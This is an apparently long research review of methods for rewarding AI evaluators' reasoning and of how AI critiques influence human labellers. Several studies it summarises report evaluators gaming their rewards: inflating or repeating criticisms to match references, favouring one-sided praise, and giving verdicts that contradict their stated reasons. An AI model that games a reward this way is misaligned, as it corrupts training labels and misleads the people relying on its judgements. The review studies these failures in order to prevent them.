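An evaluator that compares two responses can pick the better one for a bad reason. The label is still right, but training the evaluator by rewarding right verdicts strengthens whatever reasoning led to them. If the longer response is usually better in the training pairs, an evaluator can earn high rewards by favouring longer responses. It will then mislabel pairs in which the shorter response is better.

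### Right verdicts with bad reasons

One way to improve an evaluator is to have it write out its reasons first. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen et al., 2024) introduced Critic-RM, a reward model that writes a critique of a response before scoring it. To create the training data, Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if the one people preferred had the higher average score. The same model then either ranked the critiques to select the best two or combined them into summaries. Critic-RM scored 90.5% on RewardBench with ranking and 89.6% with summaries, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary reward model. Some of that gain may come from filtering the pairs, which also helped an ordinary reward model.

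Keeping only pairs with the right verdict doesn't guarantee sound critiques, as one of the paper's examples shows. The prompt asked for a time when "you had to make a difficult decision", and both responses were invented stories about a project manager. Critic-RM reasonably criticized the worse response for describing how a problem was solved rather than a decision. But it also criticized that response for being "hypothetical or fictional", which was equally true of the better one. And it found no inconsistencies in the better response, even though the manager in that story extends the deadline so that the project can finish on time.

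Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found flawed rationales for almost all wrong verdicts and some right ones. The rates among right verdicts are roughly what guessing would produce. If every wrong verdict were an unlucky guess between two responses, there would be about as many lucky guesses among the right verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 82% of pairs from HelpSteer3, so about 18% of its verdicts would be unlucky guesses and another 18% lucky ones. The lucky guesses would make up 22% of its right verdicts, close to the measured 26% with flawed rationales. The same calculation gives 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 54% for a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, but the measured rates were 34% and 44%, so guessing does not fully explain them.

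### Judging a rationale without human help

To discourage bad reasons, a developer needs a way to recognise them. The simplest is to ask another model whether the rationale is sound. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 rationales that they had labelled by hand. They also tried giving the model the human annotators' critique of the same pair and having it compare the main points. The figures show how often each approach agreed with the hand labels:

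| Checking model | No human critique | Compared with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than chance without a human critique. GPT-4o mini's 27% could mean that it tended to approve unsound rationales and reject sound ones, but a model that approved everything would also score 27% if only 13 of the 49 rationales were sound. The paper doesn't report how many were sound, so readers can't calculate the models' hit rates and false-alarm rates from these figures.

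The sample is also very small, so Gemini's 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 84%. The comparison may be biased towards the second method. The human critiques were part of the dataset, and if the researchers consulted them when labelling the rationales, a model with access to the same critiques had an obvious advantage.

This is a warning for a process critic such as DMAPO's, which has no human critique to consult, but it doesn't measure how often that critic is wrong. DMAPO's critic looks for flaws in a response, whereas these models judged another model's comparison of two responses. Accuracy also rose steeply with the strength of the model, and newer models have since overtaken all three, so a current model might do much better. Still, a critic's objections can sound convincing and be wrong about a quarter of the time or more. A developer can estimate the critic's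 error rate by checking a few hundred of its judgements by hand, which is much less work than labelling a whole dataset.

### Two ways to reward good reasons

Wang and colleagues used the human critiques to train better evaluators. Their method, Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (RM-NLHF), adds a reward when the evaluator's rationale resembles the human critique. GPT-5 mini picks out the main arguments in both, ignoring minor complaints, and counts the matches. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, the comparison uses only that error.

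Precision is the share of the evaluator's arguments that match a human argument, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the evaluator found. RM-NLHF combines them into an $F_1$ score with the same formula that ProcessBench uses for its two accuracies. The process reward, $R_{\text{process}}$, is 1 if this score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

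where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the process reward. Good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong. This loses little, because wrong verdicts rarely have good rationales, and it prevents an evaluator from earning rewards when the matching model mistakenly approves a bad one.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the rationale. It learns from the pairs that do have human critiques. If its prediction is $\hat{R}$, a right verdict earns

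$$1 + \max(0,\ \hat{R} - 1)$$

A wrong verdict still scores 0, whatever MetaRM predicts. The evaluator's rationales change as it learns, so MetaRM has to keep learning alongside it. When the researchers froze MetaRM at the start, its predictions became steadily less accurate.

Another group at Alibaba published a stricter method a month later. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, first had GPT-5 turn the annotators' comments into a checklist of separate, specific points, leaving out vague remarks. A second model then compares the evaluator's reasons with the checklist and gives each possible match a score from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad complaint can't get credit for several. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the evaluator's reasons cover:

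$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $S_i$ is the total score of the best set of matches for pair $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of points on its checklist.

For training, they use a version that also rewards putting the important reasons first:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k \qquad R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

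In this formula, $m_k$ is 1 if the evaluator's $k$th reason matches a human point and 0 if it doesn't, $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match, and $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

One of their examples shows how the rewards differ. A user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a limit of 100, which the annotators took to mean characters. They preferred Response B and made four points:

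- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads.
- Response A goes over the limit.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, both chose B. The first praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which said that the ads were under 100 characters. It didn't check whether A's were, and none of its reasons matched a human point. The second noticed A's length, the missing product name and the missing idea in B. If those three reasons were its whole list, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.75, which gives an $F_1$ score of 0.86. The rewards would be:

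| Judgement | Outcome-only | RM-NLHF | Rationale consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (right verdict, no matching reasons) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| o3 (right verdict, three matching reasons) | 1 | 1 + λ | 0.75 |
| Wrong verdict, any reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RM-NLHF still gives o3-mini's verdict the basic reward, but the stricter method treats it like a wrong verdict. The order of the reasons affects the reward only in the stricter method. If o3 had listed two irrelevant reasons first, its reward would have been (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or 0.36.

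Both groups trained their evaluators with a method called GRPO. The evaluator judges each pair eight times, and training makes the judgements with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight verdicts are right, an outcome-only reward is the same for each and the evaluator learns nothing from that pair. A reward for good reasons can still differ from one judgement to another. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning more from easy pairs, as well as from no longer rewarding lucky guesses.

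### Effects on label accuracy

Both groups compared their method with outcome-only training of the same model on the same pairs. They tested the evaluators on pairs with known reference labels, so the results measure label accuracy directly:

| Model | Test | Outcome-only | With a reward for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RM-NLHF | Average of seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| 14B, rationale consistency | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
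| 14B, rationale consistency | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| 30B, rationale consistency | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| 30B, rationale consistency | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The RM-NLHF paper gives its average as 64.8%, but the seven scores printed beside that figure average 63.4%. The gain is therefore 1.9 points, not 3.2, though accuracy still rose on all seven benchmarks. Allowing credit for good reasons after a wrong verdict lowered the average to 62.8%, a smaller loss than one calculated from the misprinted figure.

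The stricter method produced larger gains. Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for the 14-billion-parameter evaluator and from 80.3% to 84.6% for the 30-billion-parameter one. The JudgeBench results are particularly encouraging, because an evaluator can't match labels of objective correctness just by learning to sound like a human annotator. But the two methods used different models, data and benchmarks, so the larger gains don't prove that the stricter reward is better.

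These are among the clearest results in favour of process-level evaluation, but they don't isolate the value of checking reasons. The outcome-only evaluators never learned from the annotators' comments, so the process-level evaluators had more human information to learn from. Neither group reports training an evaluator to imitate the comments directly, which would be a useful control.

The extra computation is modest. In the RM-NLHF experiments, each training step took 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one, with some of the work running in parallel.

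### Effects on the reasons

Outcome-only training made the evaluators' reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 pairs and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative-writing pairs. When training also rewarded reasons, consistency rose to 37.2% and 25.3%. The two evaluators received almost the same reward for right verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked only that reward would not have noticed the difference in their reasons.

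DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the individual reasons by type. One common flaw was one-sided praise, or praising one response without comparing it with the other. It made up 17.8% of reasons before training and 62.0% after outcome-only training. An evaluator that outputs "Response B is more detailed" can be right often enough to earn a high reward, with less work than checking the details would take.

With the reward for reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. This is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 was told to keep only problems when making the checklists, so praise alone would seldom match an item. The increase under outcome-only training is more informative because that reward did not use the checklists.

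The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that they won't change it. These experiments don't test for intent, and an evaluator could praise length because doing so earned rewards, without hiding anything.

### Training other models with the evaluators

Both groups then used their evaluators to train other models. This measures how useful the evaluators are in practice, but it gives less information about individual labels.

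The RM-NLHF researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with their evaluator and another with the outcome-only version. Four AI judges compared the two on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. On average, they preferred the first model 52.3% of the time and the second 39.4%, with the rest ties. All four favoured the first model, by margins ranging from about 5 to 23 percentage points. Its responses were also shorter, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

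The evaluators differed most when choosing among eight solutions to programming problems. A solution chosen at random was right 77.1% of the time. The outcome-only evaluator's choices were right slightly less often, at 75.0%, while the RM-NLHF evaluator's were right 86.0% of the time. The gap was much smaller on mathematics problems (67.6% compared with 66.0%).

A further experiment tested the rationales more directly. Each evaluator criticised the same two responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to change only what the critique called for, wrote a revised response. The revised programs were correct 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the outcome-only evaluator's. Gemini may have fixed some errors that the critiques didn't mention, but it had the same opportunity to do so with both evaluators.

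Wang, Liu and colleagues also used Arena-Hard. The model trained with their evaluator scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with the outcome-only evaluator. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that an evaluator can easily overlook if it isn't rewarded for checking.

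### Ways to game a reward for reasons

Rewarding an evaluator's reasons instead of its verdicts doesn't work well. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the evaluator began to give verdicts that contradicted them, because the reward didn't depend on whether the verdict was right.

The RM-NLHF group tried something similar by using only MetaRM's prediction as the reward on pairs without human critiques. This gave one model its best average accuracy, 55.8%, but gave another one of its worst. On RewardBench 2, the second model's accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 52.0% when the reward also depended on the verdict. Even this version wasn't purely process-based, because MetaRM had learned from rewards that depended partly on the verdict.

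The reward for matching reasons also needed several repairs. RM-NLHF first measured only recall, and the evaluator learned to list a huge number of criticisms so that some would match. Its training reward rose while its accuracy on benchmarks fell. RM-NLHF then switched to $F_1$, which penalises irrelevant criticisms, but after longer training the evaluator began to repeat the same criticism. The instructions for the matching model now give a score of zero to any rationale that repeats itself.

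The stricter method may have a similar loophole. An extra reason at the end of the list can raise $R_{\text{rationale}}$ if it happens to match a human point, and it isn't penalised if it doesn't. Wang, Liu and colleagues limited evaluators to a fixed number of reasons in tests but not during training. They don't report any evaluator exploiting this, and listing more reasons might sometimes help an evaluator find real problems. Still, the length of the lists would be worth monitoring.

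Mixing the two kinds of reward also failed in one experiment. The RM-NLHF group used human critiques for half of the HelpSteer3 pairs and outcome-only rewards for the other half, and the resulting evaluator was worse than one trained with outcome-only rewards throughout. Using MetaRM for the second half solved the problem, raising average accuracy from 53.5% to 55.5% for one model and from 61.7% to 63.6% for another.

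The researchers blame conflicting rewards. The conflict may have arisen because half of the data encouraged careful reasons while the other half encouraged any shortcut that led to the right verdict. The difference in size between the rewards probably isn't the cause, because GRPO compares only judgements of the same pair. If a developer has human comments on only part of a dataset, using them there may therefore do harm.

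### Real flaws that earn no credit

Both methods treat the human comments as the standard, but annotators miss flaws. Suppose two responses have eight real flaws between them and the annotators mention four. An evaluator that identifies only the other four gets a rationale consistency of zero, the same as one that makes up all its reasons.

One published example comes close to this. A user asked for a list of moves for a video-game character, and the worse response wrote "novelists" instead of "movelist" and misspelled the character's name as "Valcia". The outcome-only evaluator pointed out both errors. It also said that the better response included all the required sections, which is close to the human point that the worse one left out a section on unique abilities. Its rationale consistency was zero. The human checklist also mentioned the wrong name for the game's setting and the inconsistent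 formatting, which arguably matter more than two typing errors, but the evaluator did find some evidence.

Turning comments into a checklist can also remove valid points. In another example, a user said that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 left this off the checklist as extraneous. When GPT-5 later acted as the evaluator, it criticised a response for turning to Geoffrey Howe and overlooking Douglas Hurd. That reason matched no checklist item, although an annotator had noticed the same confusion.

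Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the measure is stable by using both Qwen Plus and DeepSeek-R1 as matching models. The two gave very similar scores to the evaluators they assessed ($R^2$ = 0.983), but both compared reasons with the same checklists. If a checklist omits a real flaw, both models will give an evaluator no credit for identifying it, and their scores will still agree.

The creative-writing pairs are a better test because different people annotated them. The models' ranking on these pairs correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on HelpSteer3. This suggests that the measure doesn't depend much on one group of annotators, though both groups could overlook the same kinds of error. The HelpSteer3 test may also favour GPT-5, which wrote the checklists and was among the highest-scoring evaluators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the creative-writing pairs, for which Gemini 3 Flash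 had tidied up the annotators' comments. The researchers attribute this to Claude's strength in creative writing, and they may well be right.

The best of the 19 models tested covered only about 40% of the human points. That score is hard to judge without one for people. Several annotators commented on each HelpSteer3 pair, so one person's reasons could be scored against the others' in the same way as a model's. If people covered only half of each other's points, 40% would look quite good. The limit of five reasons also lowers the highest possible score, since five reasons can cover at most 71% of a seven-point checklist.

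Experts could test the measure's validity more directly by examining the reasons that matched nothing and counting how many described real flaws. For now, the best evidence that the measure captures something useful is that training on it made labels more accurate on JudgeBench, although it is a flawed test of any particular rationale.

### Checking objections to proofs

In mathematics, an objection is either valid or not, so it is possible to judge an evaluator's reasons without asking whether a person thought of them first. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to read a proof, list its problems and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The basic reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's:

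$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the model's score and $s$ is the expert's. If an expert gave a faulty proof 0.5, the model could earn the full reward by also giving it 0.5 and inventing a flaw to justify the score.

To prevent this, experts rated the quality of the model's analyses, and the researchers used those ratings to train a meta-verifier. It checks whether the flaws in an analysis really exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became the product

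$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required format and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. As in the rationale-consistency method, a right score with worthless reasons earns nothing.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but both figures are the meta-verifier's scores. The verifier was trained to get high scores from that same model, so some of the improvement may not be real. The accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same, so better reasons didn't directly produce better labels here, unlike in the two Alibaba studies.

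Meta-verifiers, which check the flaws an analysis reports, made it easier to combine many analyses into one label. Suppose a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a faulty proof and a 10% chance of inventing one in a sound proof. With eight independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds the real flaw is 83%, but the chance that at least one invents a flaw in the sound proof is 57%. Running more analyses would make an invented flaw even more likely. If a meta-verifier confirms 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the invented ones, the chance of at least one confirmed flaw is 80% for the faulty proof and 8% for the sound one.

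Shao and colleagues label new proofs in much this way. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks support it. The proof gets the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided enough valid analyses agree on that score. If the checks support none of the reported problems, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

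In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. The finished system reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which shows that the training worked as a whole but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

The meta-verifier differs from the models in the 49-rationale test in two ways that probably matter. It learned from experts' ratings of similar analyses, and a mathematical proof gives it something definite to check. A critic that a developer only prompts to find fault with letters or advice has neither advantage. Even in mathematics, the meta-verifier examines only the flaws that the verifier reports. It can lower the false-alarm rate, but if every analysis misses a real flaw, the faulty proof still gets full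 marks.

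## Critics that advise human labellers

DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks whether the flaws reported by another model are real. A person can do this instead, by reading a critic's list of flaws in a response and then assigning the label. Unlike DMAPO's critic, a critic used this way can't change a score directly, so a false objection does no harm if the person recognises it as false.

### What the labeller sees

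*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. The prompt asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". The critic attaches comments to particular lines. One correctly warns that a directory with a similar name would pass the check, as "/safedir2" would. Another objects that the function opens files only for reading, but the prompt didn't ask for anything else.

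The first comment is useful because checking it takes less work than thinking of it. The second could lead a labeller to mark down the code for something that isn't a flaw. A labeller might also stop looking after the last comment and overlook a bug that the critic missed. Someone who reads the comments before the code never forms an independent opinion of the code.

Suppose a share $e$ of responses are flawed. If critiques raise the share of flawed responses that people reject by $G$, and the share of sound responses that they wrongly reject by $L$, label accuracy changes by

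$$eG - (1-e)L$$

If 20% of responses are flawed, catching another 10% of the flawed ones raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. Wrongly rejecting another 2.5% of the sound ones cancels that gain.

### Flaws in summaries and bugs in code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked labellers to write as many criticisms as they could of a summary that answered a question about a longer text. Some labellers also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, ranked by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was. They could adopt any of these with a click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

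People wrote some of the summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, so the researchers knew what the labellers should find. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The help made little difference to how long they took.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the labellers' criticisms were valid. The valid share was about the same with help (71%) as without (73%), but labellers with help wrote more criticisms. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, so invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. The model had to criticise even perfect answers. In one published sample, it suggested that an answer about Bach's motets "could be phrased as a complete sentence", although the answer was already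 a complete sentence. The model gave that suggestion a very low helpfulness score.

Help also lowered labellers' ratings of the model's own summaries, which averaged 4.9 out of 7 with help and 5.6 without. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but most of the extra criticisms were minor, and there was no trusted rating to check the scores against.

The result closest to preference labelling is less encouraging. Saunders and colleagues had first given critiques to people comparing two answers, and measured their accuracy against the verdicts of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but the gains from model-written critiques were small enough that they could have been noise. The researchers dropped this approach because detecting an effect took too much labelling.

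Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a stronger critic called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

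For comparison, other contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time.

Contractors working with CriticGPT started with its comments in their review form. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments but seldom added any. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. The assisted contractors seem to have contributed mainly by removing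 bad comments.

A longer list of comments catches more real bugs and contains more invented ones. CriticGPT lets developers adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score for the critique, $n$ is the number of passages it comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much an extra comment is worth. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data. Finding out would mean collecting a separate set of labels for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

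They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the response. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. When people rerated "flawless" responses without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

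The 24% covers only responses in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so these two percentages don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. Suppose 60 of 1,000 "flawless" responses are bad and an unaided second reader would recognise all 60. If the critic flags 250 responses, including those 60, the reader would find 24% of the flagged responses bad even if the critiques didn't help at all. The critic would still be useful for deciding which labels to recheck. Asking people to rerate the flagged responses without the critiques would have separated this benefit from any help the critiques gave readers.

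McAleese and colleagues measured label accuracy directly in only one set of experiments. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers had needed many attempts to find wrong solutions that would fool people, and they suspect that a critic with only one attempt couldn't find the bugs either. This was an early version of the critic, and current models are far better at programming, so the result is weak evidence of what a critic could do today.

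### Label accuracy with different kinds of help

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how accurately people and an AI could fact-check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Trusted raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI, which searched the web, was right 87.7% of the time. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote.

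People were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%) on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. Using their labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tested ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Simply copying the AI on these sentences would be about 11 points less accurate than working alone.

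Showing only search results and relevant quotations worked better. It helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong, probably because they still had to reach their own verdict. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies people labelled about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A developer who tests a critic only with new labellers could overestimate its long-term value.

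A critique argues that something is wrong, so it is usually more like the explanations that caused over-reliance than like plain evidence. One possible remedy is to argue both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers.

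Those arguments made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three times as often as it is wrong, a 4-point loss in accuracy on its right answers cancels a 12-point gain on its wrong ones. Arguing both sides may therefore be more useful for responses that developers already have reason to doubt.

In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People given time and sources may not use them to look for errors.

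Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People could have done well just by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

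### When annotators see the verifier's reasons

Once their annotators had labelled the web agents' runs blind, Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and let them change their minds:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: kappa with the verifier | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Outcome: runs on which two annotators disagreed | 21 of 103 | 18 of 103 |
| Outcome: kappa between annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
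| Process: kappa with the verifier | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Process: runs on which two annotators disagreed | 28 of 103 | 28 of 103 |
| Process: kappa between annotators | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements (16.6%). They changed 33 of these towards the verifier's verdict, and 31 of those went from success to failure. They also changed 25 process judgements, 24 of them towards the verifier's.

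Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had applied the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the results. In another run, the agent found the names of the maps the user wanted but never included them in its answer.

Another change is harder to classify. An agent had listed services at UPS locations, and the annotator initially accepted the list because the services sounded normal for UPS. After reading the verifier's reasons and rechecking the screenshots, the annotator realised that no screenshot showed those services. The list might still have been true, but the annotator had adopted the verifier's rule that an agent must have evidence for its claims. The rule is sensible, though some users might not apply it.

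Agreement with an adviser is a poor measure of accuracy because it rises whether people accept good advice or bad. Suppose a person and an adviser each label 80 of 100 responses correctly and make independent errors. There are two possible labels, so they agree on 68 responses. Of the 32 on which they disagree, each is right about 16. If the person then switches to the adviser's label on 16 of the 32, agreement rises to 84 however the person chooses them:

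| Labels the person changes | Agreement with the adviser | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 80 |
| The 16 on which the adviser is right | 84 | 96 |
| 8 on which the adviser is right and 8 on which it is wrong | 84 | 80 |
| The 16 on which the adviser is wrong | 84 | 64 |

The Universal Verifier's apparent errors fell for the same reason. Among the runs that annotators called successes, the share it had rejected fell from 62% to 35% because the labels changed, while its verdicts stayed the same.

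The annotators disagreed less often on outcomes, but kappa fell because both now labelled more runs as failures, which made the labels more lopsided. Raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but the kappas imply that chance agreement rose more, from about 53% to 63%. Assuming both annotators approved the same share of runs, that share fell from about 39% to 25%. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure and 3 were from failure to success, which would produce a fall of almost exactly this size. Kappa for process labels fell for the same reason, although the number of disagreements didn't change.

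Seeing the verifier's reasons therefore made the annotators agree much more with the verifier but hardly any more with each other. This is some evidence that they weren't simply copying the verifier, since two people who always copied the same verdict would never disagree. But Rosset and colleagues didn't have an independent judge review the changed labels, so nobody knows how many of the changes were improvements.

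### Suggested labels on subjective tasks

Advice can have an even stronger effect when there is no correct answer to check it against. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations and chose labels for the themes in them, such as distrust of vaccines. Some also saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions came without reasons, so the experiment doesn't directly test critiques.

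Suggestions did not save time, contrary to the researchers' expectations. On the main dataset, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. Annotators with suggestions were more confident in their answers, although they did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

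The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. Without them, a majority of five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With them, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The number of excerpts labelled with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. A majority vote couldn't correct for this, because all five annotators had seen the same suggestions.

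GPT-4's $F_1$ score also rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues tested it against labels it had influenced, although its own labels hadn't changed. A developer could similarly overestimate an AI evaluator's accuracy by testing it against the judgments of people who have read its critiques. Using a different model for the advice might not fully solve the problem, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with unassisted people.

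Critiques might influence labellers less than these suggestions because labellers can check the reasons given, or more because reasons are persuasive. The experiment can't show which is true. It also used crowdworkers, and experts might be better at resisting poor suggestions.

### Spreading human judgements across a large dataset

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a pipeline that gives annotators AI help and then uses their judgements to guide AI labelling on a much larger scale. For each pair of responses, a language model writes a description of the task, a list of qualities the user probably wants, and a guideline for choosing between the responses. Annotators check and edit these before choosing. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They can ask AI assistants for help but can't leave the decision to them.

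The human-labelled pairs are called gold and the AI-labelled ones silver. The developers train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones. They then look for unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. If the reward model gives the human-preferred response a probability $p$ of being better, the number of similar pairs they retrieve is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

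where the brackets mean rounding up. A mistake leads to eight new pairs, a correct answer with a probability of 0.6 to four, and one with a probability of 0.9 to only one. Several language models label the new pairs with similar gold pairs as examples, and the developers combine their votes. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

In the next stage, the reward model checks tens of millions of existing pairs without human labelling, and those whose labels it confidently supports go into the dataset unchanged. In total, the developers collected 40 million pairs and trained their final reward models on 26 million.

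An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this data averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks for reward models. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. The two have different base models as well as different data, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the labels alone. The developers also compared curated with uncurated data and concluded that the gains came from the data's quality as well as its quantity. They credit both the human annotation and the human-labelled examples that guided the AI labellers.

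These results support the pipeline as a whole, but they don't show whether AI help made the annotators more accurate. The pipeline also makes annotators' mistakes more harmful. If an AI-written guideline leads them to prefer the wrong kind of response, that preference enters the gold pairs, which are used both as examples for the AI labellers and to test the reward model. The reward model could then learn the mistake and score well on the test by repeating it.

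### Separating help from influence

The simplest precaution is to have people record a label before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision made people less likely to rely too much on AI advice. The first label also shows which judgements the critique changed, as it did in the Universal Verifier study. However, people may become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

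A second person can then review the changed labels without knowing which version is the original. For the web agents, that would have meant reviewing only 34 outcome judgements. The reviewer should also check some of the unchanged labels, because the annotator and the critic may have made the same mistake. Developers can also withhold critiques from a random group of labellers. If a trusted reference exists for even a small sample, they can compare the two groups' accuracy to see whether the critiques help.

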